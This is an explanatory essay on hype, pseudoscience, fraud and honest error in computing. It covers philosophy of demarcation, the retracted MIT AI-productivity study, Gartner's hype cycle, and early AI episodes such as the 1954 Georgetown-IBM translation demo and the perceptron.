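# Hype and pseudoscience in computing, and how to recognise genuine progress

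## What are hype, pseudoscience, fraud and honest error in computing?

Hype in computing means claims or expectations about a technology that exceed what the evidence supports at the time. Claims can also be wrong because researchers make honest errors or, in a few cases, commit fraud. Occasionally a group forms around a doctrine and defends it whatever the tests show, which is pseudoscience. All of these have a long record in the field. Examples include predictions by the first artificial intelligence (AI) researchers, programs that supposedly shrink any file, ciphers that supposedly nobody can break, and present-day claims about quantum computers and chatbots. Experts have also long made the opposite mistake of dismissing machines and methods that went on to work.

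These distinctions matter in practice. A reader can discount an exaggeration and keep the rest, but has to throw out a fabricated result entirely. People usually drop an honest error once a colleague points it out, whereas a pseudoscientific doctrine usually survives correction.

### Defining pseudoscience

Philosophers have argued for decades over what pseudoscience is. The definition that best fits computing is Sven Ove Hansson's, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008, last revised July 2025). Hansson calls a claim pseudoscientific if it meets two conditions. First, it is unscientific, meaning that it conflicts with the most reliable knowledge available at the time. Second, it belongs to a doctrine whose leading proponents try to create the impression that the doctrine represents the most reliable knowledge on its subject. Hansson counts mathematics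 and history among the sciences, so his definition can also cover a false doctrine about algorithms.

Hansson uses three imaginary biochemists to show why the word "doctrine" matters. The first runs an experiment and concludes that a certain protein is essential to muscle contraction, but her colleagues agree that the result came from an experimental error. The second runs one sloppy experiment after another and interprets them all as showing that a particular protein has a role in contraction that other scientists don't accept. The third does equally sloppy work across unrelated topics and promotes no theory of her own. The first and third are doing bad science, but only the second is doing pseudoscience, because she is making a sustained effort to promote a view that the evidence doesn't support.

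For the same reason, most scientific fraud is not pseudoscience. A researcher who invents data to win a promotion is being unscientific and pretending otherwise, but hardly anyone calls the result pseudoscience, because it doesn't support a deviant doctrine. Hansson observes that fraudsters tend to want their results to agree with established theory, because a surprising result attracts scrutiny.

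Under his definition, whether a claim is pseudoscience also depends on when it is made. Newton's theory of gravity was excellent science in the nineteenth century, but insisting today that it is exactly true would be pseudoscience. Computing changes quickly, so a statement about what machines can or cannot do may be reasonable one year and indefensible a few years later.

### Popper's test, and whether the word is worth keeping

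The best-known test for pseudoscience is whether observation could prove a theory wrong. Pigliucci recounts in *The Demarcation Problem* how the philosopher Karl Popper arrived at it in 1919. That year Arthur Eddington photographed a solar eclipse to see whether the sun's gravity bent starlight by the amount Albert Einstein had predicted. The photographs could have proved Einstein wrong. Popper also described a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler, who immediately explained it by his theory of inferiority feelings, without having seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler would presumably now add this case to that experience.

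Popper concluded that a statement is scientific only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some conceivable observation could conflict with it. "This program sorts a million records in under a second on this laptop" is falsifiable because timing the program could show it to be false. "This program will transform your business" can't be tested this way until somebody says what would count as a failure to transform it.

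Popper's test has two problems. The first is that many pseudosciences are testable, and researchers have tested them. Astrology, one of Popper's own examples, has failed every properly controlled trial, so by the letter of his rule it is a scientific theory that happens to be false. Popper's answer, as Hansson reports it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, was that a doctrine loses its scientific status when its promoters refuse to accept a refutation. That is a good answer, but it moves the fault from the logical form of the statement to the conduct of the people defending it. The second problem is that good scientists often refuse to accept a refutation too. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newtonian mechanics predicted, astronomers kept the mechanics, looked for another explanation, and found Neptune. Most philosophers who work on the question now agree that Popper's criterion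 fails, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem*. It is still useful as a quick first filter, because a claim that nothing could refute conveys little information.

In *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem* (1983), the American philosopher Larry Laudan argued that we should stop trying to separate science from pseudoscience. A proper criterion, he said, would list conditions that every science meets and nothing else meets. Nobody had produced such a list, and he thought anyone was unlikely to, because the activities people call sciences are so varied. He added that the label has social and political effects well beyond classifying beliefs, and he called words like "pseudo-science" "hollow phrases which do only emotive work for us". He thought it better to ask how well people have tested a claim, wherever it comes from.

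Pigliucci accepts that no list of conditions separates science from pseudoscience, but denies that this matters. No list of conditions defines the word "game" either. Most games have a winner and solitaire doesn't, yet people use the word without difficulty because games resemble one another in overlapping ways. He proposes rating fields on two scales, empirical support and theoretical soundness. Particle physics scores high on both and astrology low on both, while string theory has sophisticated mathematics but no new evidence so far. The boundary between science and pseudoscience is blurred, but it still separates them. Pigliucci concedes that people would disagree about how to put numbers on the two scales.

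Laudan's advice is enough for most claims about computing. Test results can show whether a new program beats an old one, and nobody has to settle first whether its makers are scientists. But his question doesn't cover how people will respond when their claims are challenged. Hansson compares a palaeontologist who has mistaken a dinosaur's thigh bone for a mammal's with a creationist who believes that people lived alongside *Tyrannosaurus*. Both are wrong, but the palaeontologist will discuss her colleagues' objections and probably accept good ones, while the creationist has ready-made ways of evading them. The word "pseudoscience" is worth keeping for the minority of cases that resemble the creationist's.

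### Immunising strategies

An immunising strategy is a way of restating or defending a claim so that no result can count against it. Boudry (2011), in *Here be Dragons*, describes several, mostly from astrology, psychoanalysis and religious prophecy. Some forecasters word a prediction so loosely that many different events would fit it, then point to whichever one occurred. Other people start with a specific, exciting claim and reduce it to a trivial one when it runs into difficulty. Others keep both claims in use, asserting the bold one to admirers and the safe one to critics, and may then accuse the critics of misrepresenting them. Boudry and Braeckman (2011), in *Immunizing Strategies and Epistemic Defense Mechanisms*, call this the "motte and bailey", a name they take from the philosopher Nicholas Shackel. It refers to a medieval castle whose owner lived on pleasant open land (the bailey)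 and retreated to an ugly stone tower (the motte) when attacked.

All of this applies to software. Suppose a company sells a program that detects lying from the rhythm of a person's typing. An independent laboratory tests it and finds that it does no better than chance. The company replies that the volunteers knew about the test and that nervousness distorted their typing. The laboratory gets the same result with people who don't know about the test, and the company says that the laboratory used last year's version. When the current version also fails, the company's engineers say that the product was never a lie detector and only flags "moments worth a second look", although the sales brochure still calls it a lie detector.

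Any one of those replies might be true, so immunising strategies are hard to spot from a single exchange. Scientists protect their theories too. Boudry follows the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that every research programme surrounds its core ideas with adjustable assumptions, and that an adjustment should be judged by whether it achieves anything besides saving the core. The astronomers who defended Newton proposed that there was another planet and predicted roughly where to find it. The typing company could likewise specify the version, the test conditions and the accuracy it expects, then let the laboratory run the trial again. If the company won't do this after three failures, there is little reason to run a fourth trial.

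Critics of a technology can also make their claims impossible to disprove. For example, someone might say that computers cannot "really" translate, then redefine "really" each time a translation program improves.

### Four kinds of unfounded claim

Claims about computing that go beyond the evidence fall into four kinds: hype, pseudoscience, fraud and honest error. They differ in how much of the claim is true, what the claimant knows, and what happens after the claim fails a test.

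The most common case is a real advance that is exaggerated. A speech recogniser transcribes clear studio recordings almost perfectly, and its maker advertises it as a replacement for court stenographers, who work with mumbling, interruptions and regional accents. The maker is claiming more than the demonstration showed. Later versions may be good enough to justify the claim, so the definition of hype has to include the words "at the time".

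An honest error is a false result that the person reporting it believes is real. For example, a team might train a program to recognise tumours in scans, report very high accuracy, and then learn that the training set included copies of the test scans, so the program had been trained on the answers. If the team withdraws the result, the error is embarrassing but an ordinary part of science.

In a fraud, the person making the claim knows that the evidence is false. Some frauds are academic, such as papers based on invented data. Others are commercial, such as the cruder cases of AI-washing, in which a company sells a product by making false claims about its use of AI.

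A protected doctrine is pseudoscience in Hansson's sense, defended with immunising strategies, that people keep believing after it fails tests. One example is the belief behind some face-reading software that a photograph reveals a person's character. People who promote such a doctrine may be entirely sincere.

A claim can move from one kind to another. Pigliucci gives the example of cold fusion, the report that a tabletop apparatus had produced nuclear fusion at ordinary temperatures. It began as a legitimate scientific claim, but became pseudoscience when a small group refused to abandon it after experiments had refuted it. The original announcement did not determine this outcome, so outsiders learn more from how people respond to a failed test than from how confident they sounded beforehand.

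### A fraud that experts believed

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a paper online that looked like the best evidence yet that AI speeds up research. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) described a large, unnamed American company that had given 1,018 materials scientists an AI tool for designing new compounds. Teams received the tool in random order, in three waves starting in May 2022, so that he could compare scientists who had it with those still waiting. He reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and that product prototypes using the new compounds rose by 17%. He also reported that output rose by 81% among the top tenth of scientists while the bottom third gained little, and that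 82% of the scientists said they enjoyed their work less.

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, called the work "fantastic", and his colleague David Autor said he was "floored". According to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*, the European Central Bank and the research service of the US Congress referred to it.

The Wall Street Journal investigation *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* (Dugan and Lahart, November 2025) reports that Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, wrote to Acemoglu and Autor on January 5, 2025, with doubts about the study. He thought the tool was too good for its supposed date. He could think of only two American materials companies with that many scientists, 3M and Corning, and wondered why a firm would keep quiet about such a valuable invention. The two professors looked into the matter and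 took it to MIT's disciplinary committee in February. In May, MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked the site hosting the paper to mark it as withdrawn.

MIT cited student privacy law and did not disclose the outcome of its review, though its statement refers to "misconduct". The rest of the evidence comes mainly from the reporters Dugan and Lahart. 3M and Corning each told them that it had run no such experiment and had shared no data. The United Nations agency that handles web address disputes found that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered corningresearch.com. The number of research teams in the company fell from 421 to 221 between two drafts five months apart. Toner-Rodgers told fellow students that the data were real and that he had faked only the agreement allowing him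 to use them, after the company tried to pull out. Dugan and Lahart conclude that he appears to have invented the entire study.

Informed readers accepted the paper largely because their expertise was in other fields. To an economist it read like professional work. It did contain statistical slips. In an appendix, for example, Toner-Rodgers marked one estimate as significant at the 1% level, although by the usual calculation its standard error leaves it short of even the 5% level. But a reader could put such slips down to carelessness, and the stranger oddities were in the materials science. In *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, the materials scientist Ben Shindel (2025) pointed out that hardly any company employs a thousand people to discover materials in fields as far apart as metal alloys and biomaterials. The paper also scored the novelty of all these materials on a single scale of structural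 similarity, which makes little sense when one is an alloy and another a polymer. Every result was clear-cut, whereas a real trial on such a messy subject would have produced some ambiguous ones. Shindel was writing after MIT's announcement and admits the advantage of hindsight, which Elkan did not have. Elkan's letter is therefore better evidence that a reader with the right background could have caught the problem in time.

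The company's anonymity also mattered, because it left nobody outside to ask. So did trust within the department and the scarcity of good data on a subject many people wanted to write about. The findings were also believable. They matched neither Autor's hope that AI would narrow gaps between workers nor Acemoglu's doubt that it would raise productivity much, so they looked like real results rather than ones invented to please. Shindel saw the press coverage when the paper appeared but did not open the paper, because he found it reasonable that researchers with AI tools would get more done. This fits Hansson's remark that fraudsters stay close to what people already expect.

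### Judging the claim and not the technology

The paper's collapse removed one piece of evidence that AI helps materials scientists, but it did not show that AI doesn't help them. A reader who went from believing "AI raises discovery by 44%" to believing "AI is useless in the laboratory" would still hold an unsupported belief. A technology can work even when most of what people say about it is false. A question that names the system, the task and the size of the effect is therefore more useful than "Is AI hype?" or "Does quantum computing work?"

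A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. A baseline is the existing method against which people compare a new one. A base rate is how common something is in the population being tested. Suppose a company advertises that its program for detecting fraudulent insurance claims is right 99% of the time. If 1% of claims are fraudulent, a program that labels every claim honest is also right 99% of the time, but it catches no fraud.

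## Why do new technologies attract inflated claims, and do they follow a hype cycle?

New technologies attract inflated claims mainly because people have to decide whether to fund them, buy them or write about them before anyone knows what they can do. Disappointment often follows. Most technologies don't seem to follow the hype cycle, the pattern of hype, disappointment and recovery shown in a famous chart that the American consultancy Gartner has published since 1995. Many people in business expect a recovery because of the chart, but the evidence for the cycle is poor.

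### Why claims run ahead of the evidence

Nobody can measure the value of uses that people haven't invented yet. One Gartner analyst remembers that many people mocked early smartphones, asking who would pay for one when all they wanted was to make a call. Those people had no better evidence than the enthusiasts did. A buyer can judge a mature product by looking at test results and talking to existing customers, but mostly has to choose between competing predictions when judging a new one.

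Competition for money favours the most optimistic claims, even when everybody is honest. Suppose ten start-ups are writing software that will save an accountant five hours a week. Each founder makes an honest estimate of the saving, and the estimates range from two hours to nine. An investor who picks the most promising proposal will fund the founder who estimated nine, so the claim that attracts the money and publicity is nearly twice the true figure. Founders who notice this have a reason to exaggerate on purpose, and so do scientists who compete for grants.

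Investors may even fund a company whose claims they doubt. A venture capital fund can lose only what it puts into a start-up, but it can make many times that amount. A one-in-twenty chance of getting back forty times the stake gives an average return of double the stake, so the investment makes sense even though it will probably fail. A large investment in a company is therefore weak evidence that its claims are true.

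Managers who buy technology can pay for something that never works, or ignore something their competitors use to overtake them. Jackie Fenn, the Gartner analyst who drew the first hype cycle, thinks companies more often risk their survival by moving too late than too early. Whether or not she is right, the fear of missing out pushes managers to buy a technology before there is enough evidence that it works. Managers can also explain a failure more easily if they bought what everybody else was buying.

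Press coverage adds to the hype. Linden and Fenn (2003) blamed the early excitement about a new technology mainly on journalists speculating about its prospects, in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, a report for Gartner's clients. That seems a little unfair, since journalists get much of their material from companies and researchers who want attention.

### Words that credit machines with human abilities

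Some exaggeration comes from the names programmers choose, even though the names make no difference to what the computer does. In his 1976 paper *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, the AI researcher Drew McDermott criticised his colleagues for giving parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL. He called these "wishful mnemonics", because a programmer who labels a piece of code UNDERSTAND may start to believe that it understands something without having shown that it does. He suggested renaming the code G0034 and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it carried out some part of understanding. He also thought that the General Problem Solver, a celebrated early program that solved puzzles, would have caused less needless excitement if it had been called the "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

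McDermott worried that researchers would fool themselves, but LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, worry more that other people will be fooled. Polysemy means that one word has several related meanings, and they call it strategic when people benefit from using two of those meanings at once. They coin the word "glosslighting" for a one-word version of the motte and bailey, in which someone uses a technical term that brings a more impressive everyday meaning to mind, then retreats to the technical meaning when somebody objects.

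One of their examples is "agent". In everyday and philosophical use, an agent has goals and intentions, and sometimes bears moral responsibility. In AI the word can mean any program that turns inputs into outputs. A typical "agentic" product, they say, is a loop in which a language model writes text, other software acts on it, and the process repeats until it meets a stopping condition. Another example is "reasoning". "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" popularised prompting a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. Despite its title, the paper left open whether the network was really reasoning.

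LaCroix and colleagues stress that nobody has to intend to deceive. Researchers coin a term, and journalists reasonably treat it as standard because it appears in research papers. Headlines then spread the everyday meaning, and companies use the now familiar word in advertising and investor pitches.

The argument relies on examples, which show the double meanings clearly but not how much they affect what investors pay or what the public believes. Modest descriptions can also mislead. Calling an AI agent "just a loop" may be accurate, but a buyer can't tell from that which jobs the agent can finish. One could also describe a program that beats every chess grandmaster as a loop that compares numbers. McDermott's remedy, removing the flattering name and then requiring a demonstration, addresses both errors.

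### When high expectations help

Hype also has defenders. The Dutch scholar Harro van Lente and others have developed a field called the sociology of expectations, which studies how promises about a technology affect the people who build it. In their view, promises help to organise work. A new technology often needs laboratories, suppliers, investors and customers to act at about the same time, and none of them wants to go first. If they all expect the technology to arrive, each has a reason to start. Once funders have accepted a promise, researchers also come under pressure to keep it.

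The computer chip is the best example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted from a few years of data that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year. In 1975 he changed this to every two years. His prediction went far beyond his evidence, but it helped to organise the work that made it come true. Chipmakers tried to keep to the schedule, partly because each assumed its rivals would, and from the 1990s the industry published roadmaps so that equipment suppliers knew what to have ready and when. The doubling went on for decades.

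Still, the work that expectations organise can succeed only if it is physically possible. In 2013 van Lente and his colleagues Charlotte Spitters and Alexander Peine compared the hype around internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, which are materials that carry electricity without resistance and need less cooling than earlier superconductors. The pattern of hype differed greatly among the three, as did each field's ability to cope with disappointment. High-temperature superconductors attracted plenty of money and talent in the late 1980s, but almost all power lines are still made of ordinary metal.

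People who argue that hype does more good than harm also tend to pick successes as their examples. Moore didn't need to exaggerate. He predicted how fast a specific quantity would grow, so anyone could check each year whether the industry was keeping up. People can use a shared target like this to coordinate investment without overstating what already works.

### Gartner's chart

Fenn drew the hype cycle in 1995, during her first year at Gartner. She had noticed that one new technology after another went through a burst of excitement and then a slump, so she sketched a curve and put some current technologies on it. John Bunyan's religious allegory *The Pilgrim's Progress* inspired her names for the stages. Clients liked the sketch and asked her at conferences when she would update it. Gartner now publishes more than a hundred versions, which together have covered nearly 2,000 technologies.

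Linden and Fenn describe five stages. The first, the "technology trigger", is a breakthrough, demonstration or even press release that attracts attention when there are usually only prototypes. At the "peak of inflated expectations", start-ups rush into the market, and many companies are interested in the technology but hardly any have adopted it. In the "trough of disillusionment", some early trials fail in public, journalists move on, and many suppliers merge or close, while the survivors keep improving their products. On the "slope of enlightenment", companies learn what the technology is good for, and adoption grows from under 5% of likely users to about 30%. The technology then reaches the "plateau of productivity", and ordinary companies start buying it.

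The hype cycle chart joins a bell curve of excitement on the left to an S-curve of performance on the right, which improves slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off. The height of the line therefore measures excitement at first, but later measures how well the technology works and how many people use it. Linden and Fenn explain that analysts position young technologies mainly by their hype and give hype less weight for older ones. They also remark that the hype around a fully mature technology usually disappears. A graph of excitement alone would therefore finish near the bottom.

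The timing is also loose. Linden and Fenn allowed two to four years for fast technologies, five to eight for normal ones and one or two decades for slow ones. Mark Raskino, who wrote a book about the cycle with Fenn, gave a range of 10 to 30 years in The Irish Times' *Charting innovations' path along the 'Hype Cycle'*.

Linden and Fenn also describe exceptions to the cycle. "Fast-track" technologies skip the peak and the trough. "Phoenix" technologies swing repeatedly between enthusiasm and disillusionment, and one of their examples was AI, whose funding had already collapsed more than once. "Ghost" technologies basically work but attract too few users, and others become "extinct" when a rival replaces them. Each of these observations is sensible, but together they cover almost anything that could happen to a technology, which comes close to building an immunising strategy into the model.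 In 2003, for example, Linden and Fenn listed video on demand among both the slow technologies and the ghosts. It later became an ordinary way to watch television, but if it had vanished, the ghost label would have fitted just as well, so nobody could have used the labels in 2003 to predict what would happen.

### How analysts decide where a technology goes

Analysts decide as a group where to place each dot on the curve, though a reader could easily mistake its position for a measurement. They consult stock market activity, media mentions, client enquiries, supplier briefings and sometimes Google Trends, but they have no formula that turns these into a position.

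Gartner analysts have told researchers how they place technologies, shown as dots, on a hype cycle chart. Many specialists share responsibility for the dots, and the people who assemble the chart have to get them all to agree. One analyst, who might answer for four or five dots out of 25, said that 50 or 60 people might argue over a chart, and that in some cases as many as 400 are involved. Colleagues demand evidence for each placement, even though it is hard to find. The same analyst described haggling over whether a technology belonged at the bottom of the trough. These arguments probably catch some mistakes. Analysts admitted that people who study a technology for years tend to think it more advanced than it is, and that inexperienced colleagues like to move their dots forward every year whether or not anything has changed.

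Some of Gartner's working rules make technologies look as if they follow the curve. "We never go backwards," one analyst said, because moving a dot back would mean admitting a mistake. If a technology stalls, analysts can leave its dot where it is until the market catches up. Gartner has broken this rule, moving two entries on its AI chart forward in 2023 and back in 2024. At least one group of analysts also removes technologies after three years to make room for new ones, so readers can't tell whether a missing technology failed, succeeded or reached the limit. Gartner's analysts also left the early smartphone off the chart, and they now use that omission as a warning to new recruits.

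Gartner's chart can also affect the technologies it describes. One analyst knew of large American banks that used it to decide how to spend their innovation budgets. Another said that suppliers sometimes change their plans to suit it. When a technology loses funding after Gartner moves it towards the trough, the move may be part of the reason.

### Do technologies follow the curve?

Gartner's old charts can't show whether technologies follow the hype cycle, because its analysts assumed the curve when they positioned each technology, and a technology that they only ever move forward along the curve will appear to follow it. The charts are still the easiest data to use, and the strongest evidence for the cycle comes from them. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites a study of 151 technologies as having shown that most of them pass through all five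 stages before winning wide acceptance. That study, *Picking the ICT technology winners* (Kaivo-oja, Lauraeus and Knudsen, 2020), analysed the positions Gartner gave to technologies between 2008 and 2017. Those ten years are also too short a period to see the whole life of a technology when it lasts ten to thirty years.

In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) also used Gartner's own records and reported "incongruences" between them and the model. Their result deserves more weight than the favourable one because the data were biased towards the curve and still didn't fit it well. They suggested that researchers could still study peaks, disappointments and recoveries within older models of how technologies develop, without necessarily keeping the hype cycle.

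In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), the venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's annual charts of emerging technologies, on which more than 200 technologies had appeared. Only a handful, including cloud computing and 3D printing, had appeared early and then moved through the stages roughly as expected. Over 50 appeared in only one year, and about a fifth of those that stayed for several years became obsolete before they had any mainstream success. Mullany's firm, Icon Ventures, said the predictions had held up "not that well." Technologies on the first chart, from 1995, had varied outcomes. Object-oriented programming, a way of organising code, became commonplace, "emergent computing" vanished from public discussion, and speech recognition, which seemed nearly ready, took decades longer to mature.

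Mullany's findings rest on his own judgements about what counted as success, and on a chart that drops entries to save space. But an August 2024 article in The Economist, *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, reached a similar conclusion. It traced breakthrough technologies over time and estimated that perhaps a fifth go from excitement through despondency to widespread use. Many others came into wide use without a crash. Of the technologies that did fall into the trough, about six in ten never came out.

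Taken together, these two estimates suggest how many technologies crash. About 20 out of 100 complete the cycle. If those 20 are the four in ten that climb out of the trough, then about 50 fell into it. On these figures, about half of all technologies never crash, and most of those that do crash do not recover. The numbers are rough because they depend on what counts as a breakthrough and how long one waits for a recovery. For example, someone who counted speech recognition as a failure in 2000 would have had to reclassify it later.

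Academic research has found only limited support for the hype cycle curve. *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) noted that researchers had had little success confirming it experimentally. It also tried to give the curve a theoretical basis and found a qualitative match in publications about organic light-emitting diodes, which are used in many phone screens, so some technologies probably do follow a similar pattern. In *Does Gartner's Hype Cycle Theory Match Practice?* (2025), Badenhorst, Mashabane and colleagues reviewed the literature and found methodological flaws and oversimplification, along with some benefits. They called for a mathematical version of the model, tested against data. Without one, nobody can say how deep a trough should be or how long it should last, and it is hard to know what observation would count against the model.

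### What the chart can and cannot predict

Fenn presents the chart as "a mirror held up to reality" rather than a prophecy, and points out that booms and busts have happened throughout history, citing tulips and railways among other examples. She is also pleased that a colleague used it in 1999 to predict the dotcom crash. This is a reasonable defence of the left-hand side of the curve. People do get overexcited, and a buyer considering a heavily publicised technology with hardly any working products should expect problems.

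Her examples don't support the right-hand side of the curve, though. Investors lost fortunes on railways, which still went on to cross continents. Tulip bulbs never regained their price after Dutch speculators lost money on them in 1637. During the crashes, a graph of enthusiasm would have looked much the same for both. Gartner nevertheless tells clients that its method shows how a technology "will evolve over time", which is a stronger claim than saying that it reflects people's enthusiasm.

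Linden and Fenn told companies not to buy a technology just because it was fashionable, and not to dismiss one just because it had disappointed people. This advice is better than the chart it comes with, because it is sound whether or not a technology follows the curve. Linden and Fenn also said that other methods, which rate the options against one another, work better for choosing between technologies.

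BigDATAwire's *GenAI Begins Journey Into Trough of Disillusionment* (2024) reported that in August 2024 Gartner placed generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, just past the peak of its hype cycle and heading into the trough. Gartner was judging the market's mood and maturity. Its judgement gave no reason to think that the systems would stop improving, and they continued to improve.

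A slump in enthusiasm is, if anything, slight evidence against a technology, because nearly every hyped technology that fails disappoints its supporters first, whereas many successful ones never have a slump. Supporters of a struggling technology often treat its slump as a good sign because the internet had one too, but they overlook the technologies that never recovered. Judging whether a technology will recover requires looking at its products and their users. Linden and Fenn did this in 2003 with biometrics, the identification of people by their fingerprints or faces. Press coverage was unfavourable, but they could point to affordable systems that already worked in niche uses.

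## What went wrong in the first two AI booms?

The first two AI booms went wrong mainly because researchers solved small problems they had picked themselves, then assumed that the same methods would solve large ones. The first boom ran from the mid-1950s to about 1970, and the second filled most of the 1980s. Several of the ideas behind these booms worked decades later, after most funders had given up on those ideas. There is good evidence for an "AI winter", a collapse of money and interest, in the late 1980s. The evidence for one in the 1970s is weak, although popular histories describe a winter after each boom.

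### Sixty sentences of Russian

On January 7, 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian fed Russian sentences into a computer, which printed English translations within seconds. One translation read, "The quality of coal is determined by calory content." IBM had built the system with Georgetown University, and newspapers reported the demonstration on their front pages. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, forecast that computers might be translating whole subject areas in several languages "five, perhaps three, years hence".

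In *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, Hutchins reconstructs how the program worked. It had six rules and a vocabulary of 250 items, counting word stems and endings separately. Each item had at most two English equivalents, plus number tags that determined which rule the computer applied. For example, Russian puts the words for "major general" in the opposite order, so the team gave *gyeneral* the tag 21 and *mayor* the tag 110. When the computer reached a word tagged 110, it looked back for one tagged 21 and, if it found one, swapped the two words.

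The team had written the dictionary to suit about sixty sentences, most of them on chemistry. None was a question or contained a negative or a subordinate clause. Russian has no words for "the" and "a", so the team mostly chose sentences that sounded acceptable in English without them. The program did produce the translations, so this wasn't fraud. With a bigger dictionary, it could also have handled other chemistry sentences of the same pattern, such as "Iron is obtained out of ore". But the newspapers liked the non-chemistry sentences best, and Hutchins concludes that the team had tailored the dictionary entries for those to the demonstration.

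Dostert told reporters that about 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. He had no evidence for this, and there was good reason to doubt it. A ten-word sentence has 1,024 possible combinations of translations if each word has two, and nearly ten million if a larger dictionary gives each word five. The rules chose between translations by looking at neighbouring words, but the right choice often depends on a distant part of the text or on what the reader knows about the world.

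The demonstration did raise money. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) gave Georgetown about $400,000 over three years and later nearly $1.5 million more. Once they had the money, the researchers studied the 1954 method for a few months and dropped it.

Ten years later, the American agencies paying for this research asked the National Academy of Sciences to review it. The academy's committee, ALPAC, published its findings in *Language and Machines* (1966). The report cited a test that compared people reading Russian physics papers in the US Air Force's machine translation with people reading human translations. Readers of the raw machine output were 21% slower, and their comprehension was 29% lower. After human editors had corrected the output, comprehension was still 13% lower. Editing also used up the savings, since the Air Force's edited machine translations cost about $36 per thousand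 Russian words, while outside translators charged $33. There was no shortage of translators either. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in a typical month.

The committee printed some of the 1954 sentences beside output from 1964 that was much harder to read, and called the early results "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins objects that the committee was comparing general-purpose systems with a showcase built for a few sentences. That is true, but the committee seems to have understood the difference, since it had described the early sentences as "simple or selected". Hutchins's stronger criticism, in *ALPAC* (1996), is that the committee considered only the American government's need to read Russian and ignored businesses that worked in other languages.

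Machine translation survived ALPAC, although many people believe the report killed it. American government money did largely dry up for about two decades, but some projects had already ended, including Georgetown's, which received no funding after 1963, and others survived into the 1970s. The committee's famous figure of $20 million spent on the subject is misleading because it included computer equipment and unrelated linguistics. Hutchins puts the true total nearer $12–13 million. Peter Toma, who had worked at Georgetown, went on to build Systran, a translation system that the US Air Force and the European Commission used for many years. Machine translation is now an everyday tool, although it learns from huge collections of text instead of using Dostert's hand-written rules.

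### The perceptron

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt instead tried to build a machine that learned from examples. His perceptron was a network of simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. The hardware version, the Mark I, had a grid of 400 light sensors, according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*.

Rosenblatt (1958) announced in his laboratory's magazine that a machine would soon recognise its surroundings "without any human training or control". His evidence was a mathematical theory and simulations on an IBM computer. He calculated that a small perceptron trained on 100 squares and 100 circles would correctly classify 92% of the figures it had been trained on and 85% of new ones. This was impressive for 1958, but it depended on an experimenter supplying the right answers during training. Rosenblatt admitted that without those answers, the same perceptron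 ended up giving one response to everything it was shown.

Newspapers went much further. The New York Times reported on July 8, 1958, that the US Navy, which was funding the work, expected the machine to walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. A Tulsa paper's headline described a "Frankenstein Monster". Rosenblatt (1961) complained in *Principles of Neurodynamics* that the press had shown the discretion of "a pack of happy bloodhounds". But he was partly to blame. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* quotes him in 1958 claiming that people could build conscious brains that reproduced themselves on an assembly line.

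In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT worked out mathematically what perceptrons could not do. The best-known example is exclusive-or, a function of two inputs that gives 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a single unit has to compute it. The unit multiplies the first input by a weight *a* and the second by a weight *b*, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total is greater than a threshold *t*. Training can set *a*, *b* and *t* to any values. The four possible pairs of inputs impose four conditions:

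- For inputs 0 and 0 the output must be 0, so *t* must be at least 0.
- For inputs 1 and 0 the output must be 1, so *a* must be greater than *t*.
- For inputs 0 and 1 the output must be 1, so *b* must be greater than *t*.
- For inputs 1 and 1 the output must be 0, so *a* + *b* must be no greater than *t*.

These conditions contradict one another. Since *b* is greater than *t*, and *t* is at least 0, *b* is positive. Then *a* + *b* is greater than *a*, which is greater than *t*, so the last condition fails. Training cannot help, because no suitable weights exist. On a graph, the four pairs of inputs are the corners of a square. A single unit can only divide the square along one straight line, and no straight line separates two opposite corners from the other two.

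An extra layer removes the limit. In that layer, an OR unit adds the inputs and switches on if the total exceeds 0.5, and an AND unit switches on if the total exceeds 1.5. The output unit subtracts the AND unit's value from the OR unit's and switches on if the result exceeds 0.5.

| First input | Second input | OR unit | AND unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
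| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The extra units turn the four pairs of inputs into new pairs that a straight line can separate.

Minsky and Papert studied perceptrons with a layer of fixed detectors, each connected to part of a picture. Training adjusted only the weights between the detectors and the output. Popular accounts often credit Minsky and Papert with proving that neural networks can't compute exclusive-or, but a single detector connected to both inputs can compute it. Their theorems concern how much of the picture a detector has to cover. They proved that a perceptron can tell whether the number of black dots is odd only if at least one detector depends on every dot. To tell whether a shape is all in one piece, detectors have to depend on more and more dots as the picture grows. A perceptron that works on a tiny picture may therefore be useless on a large one.

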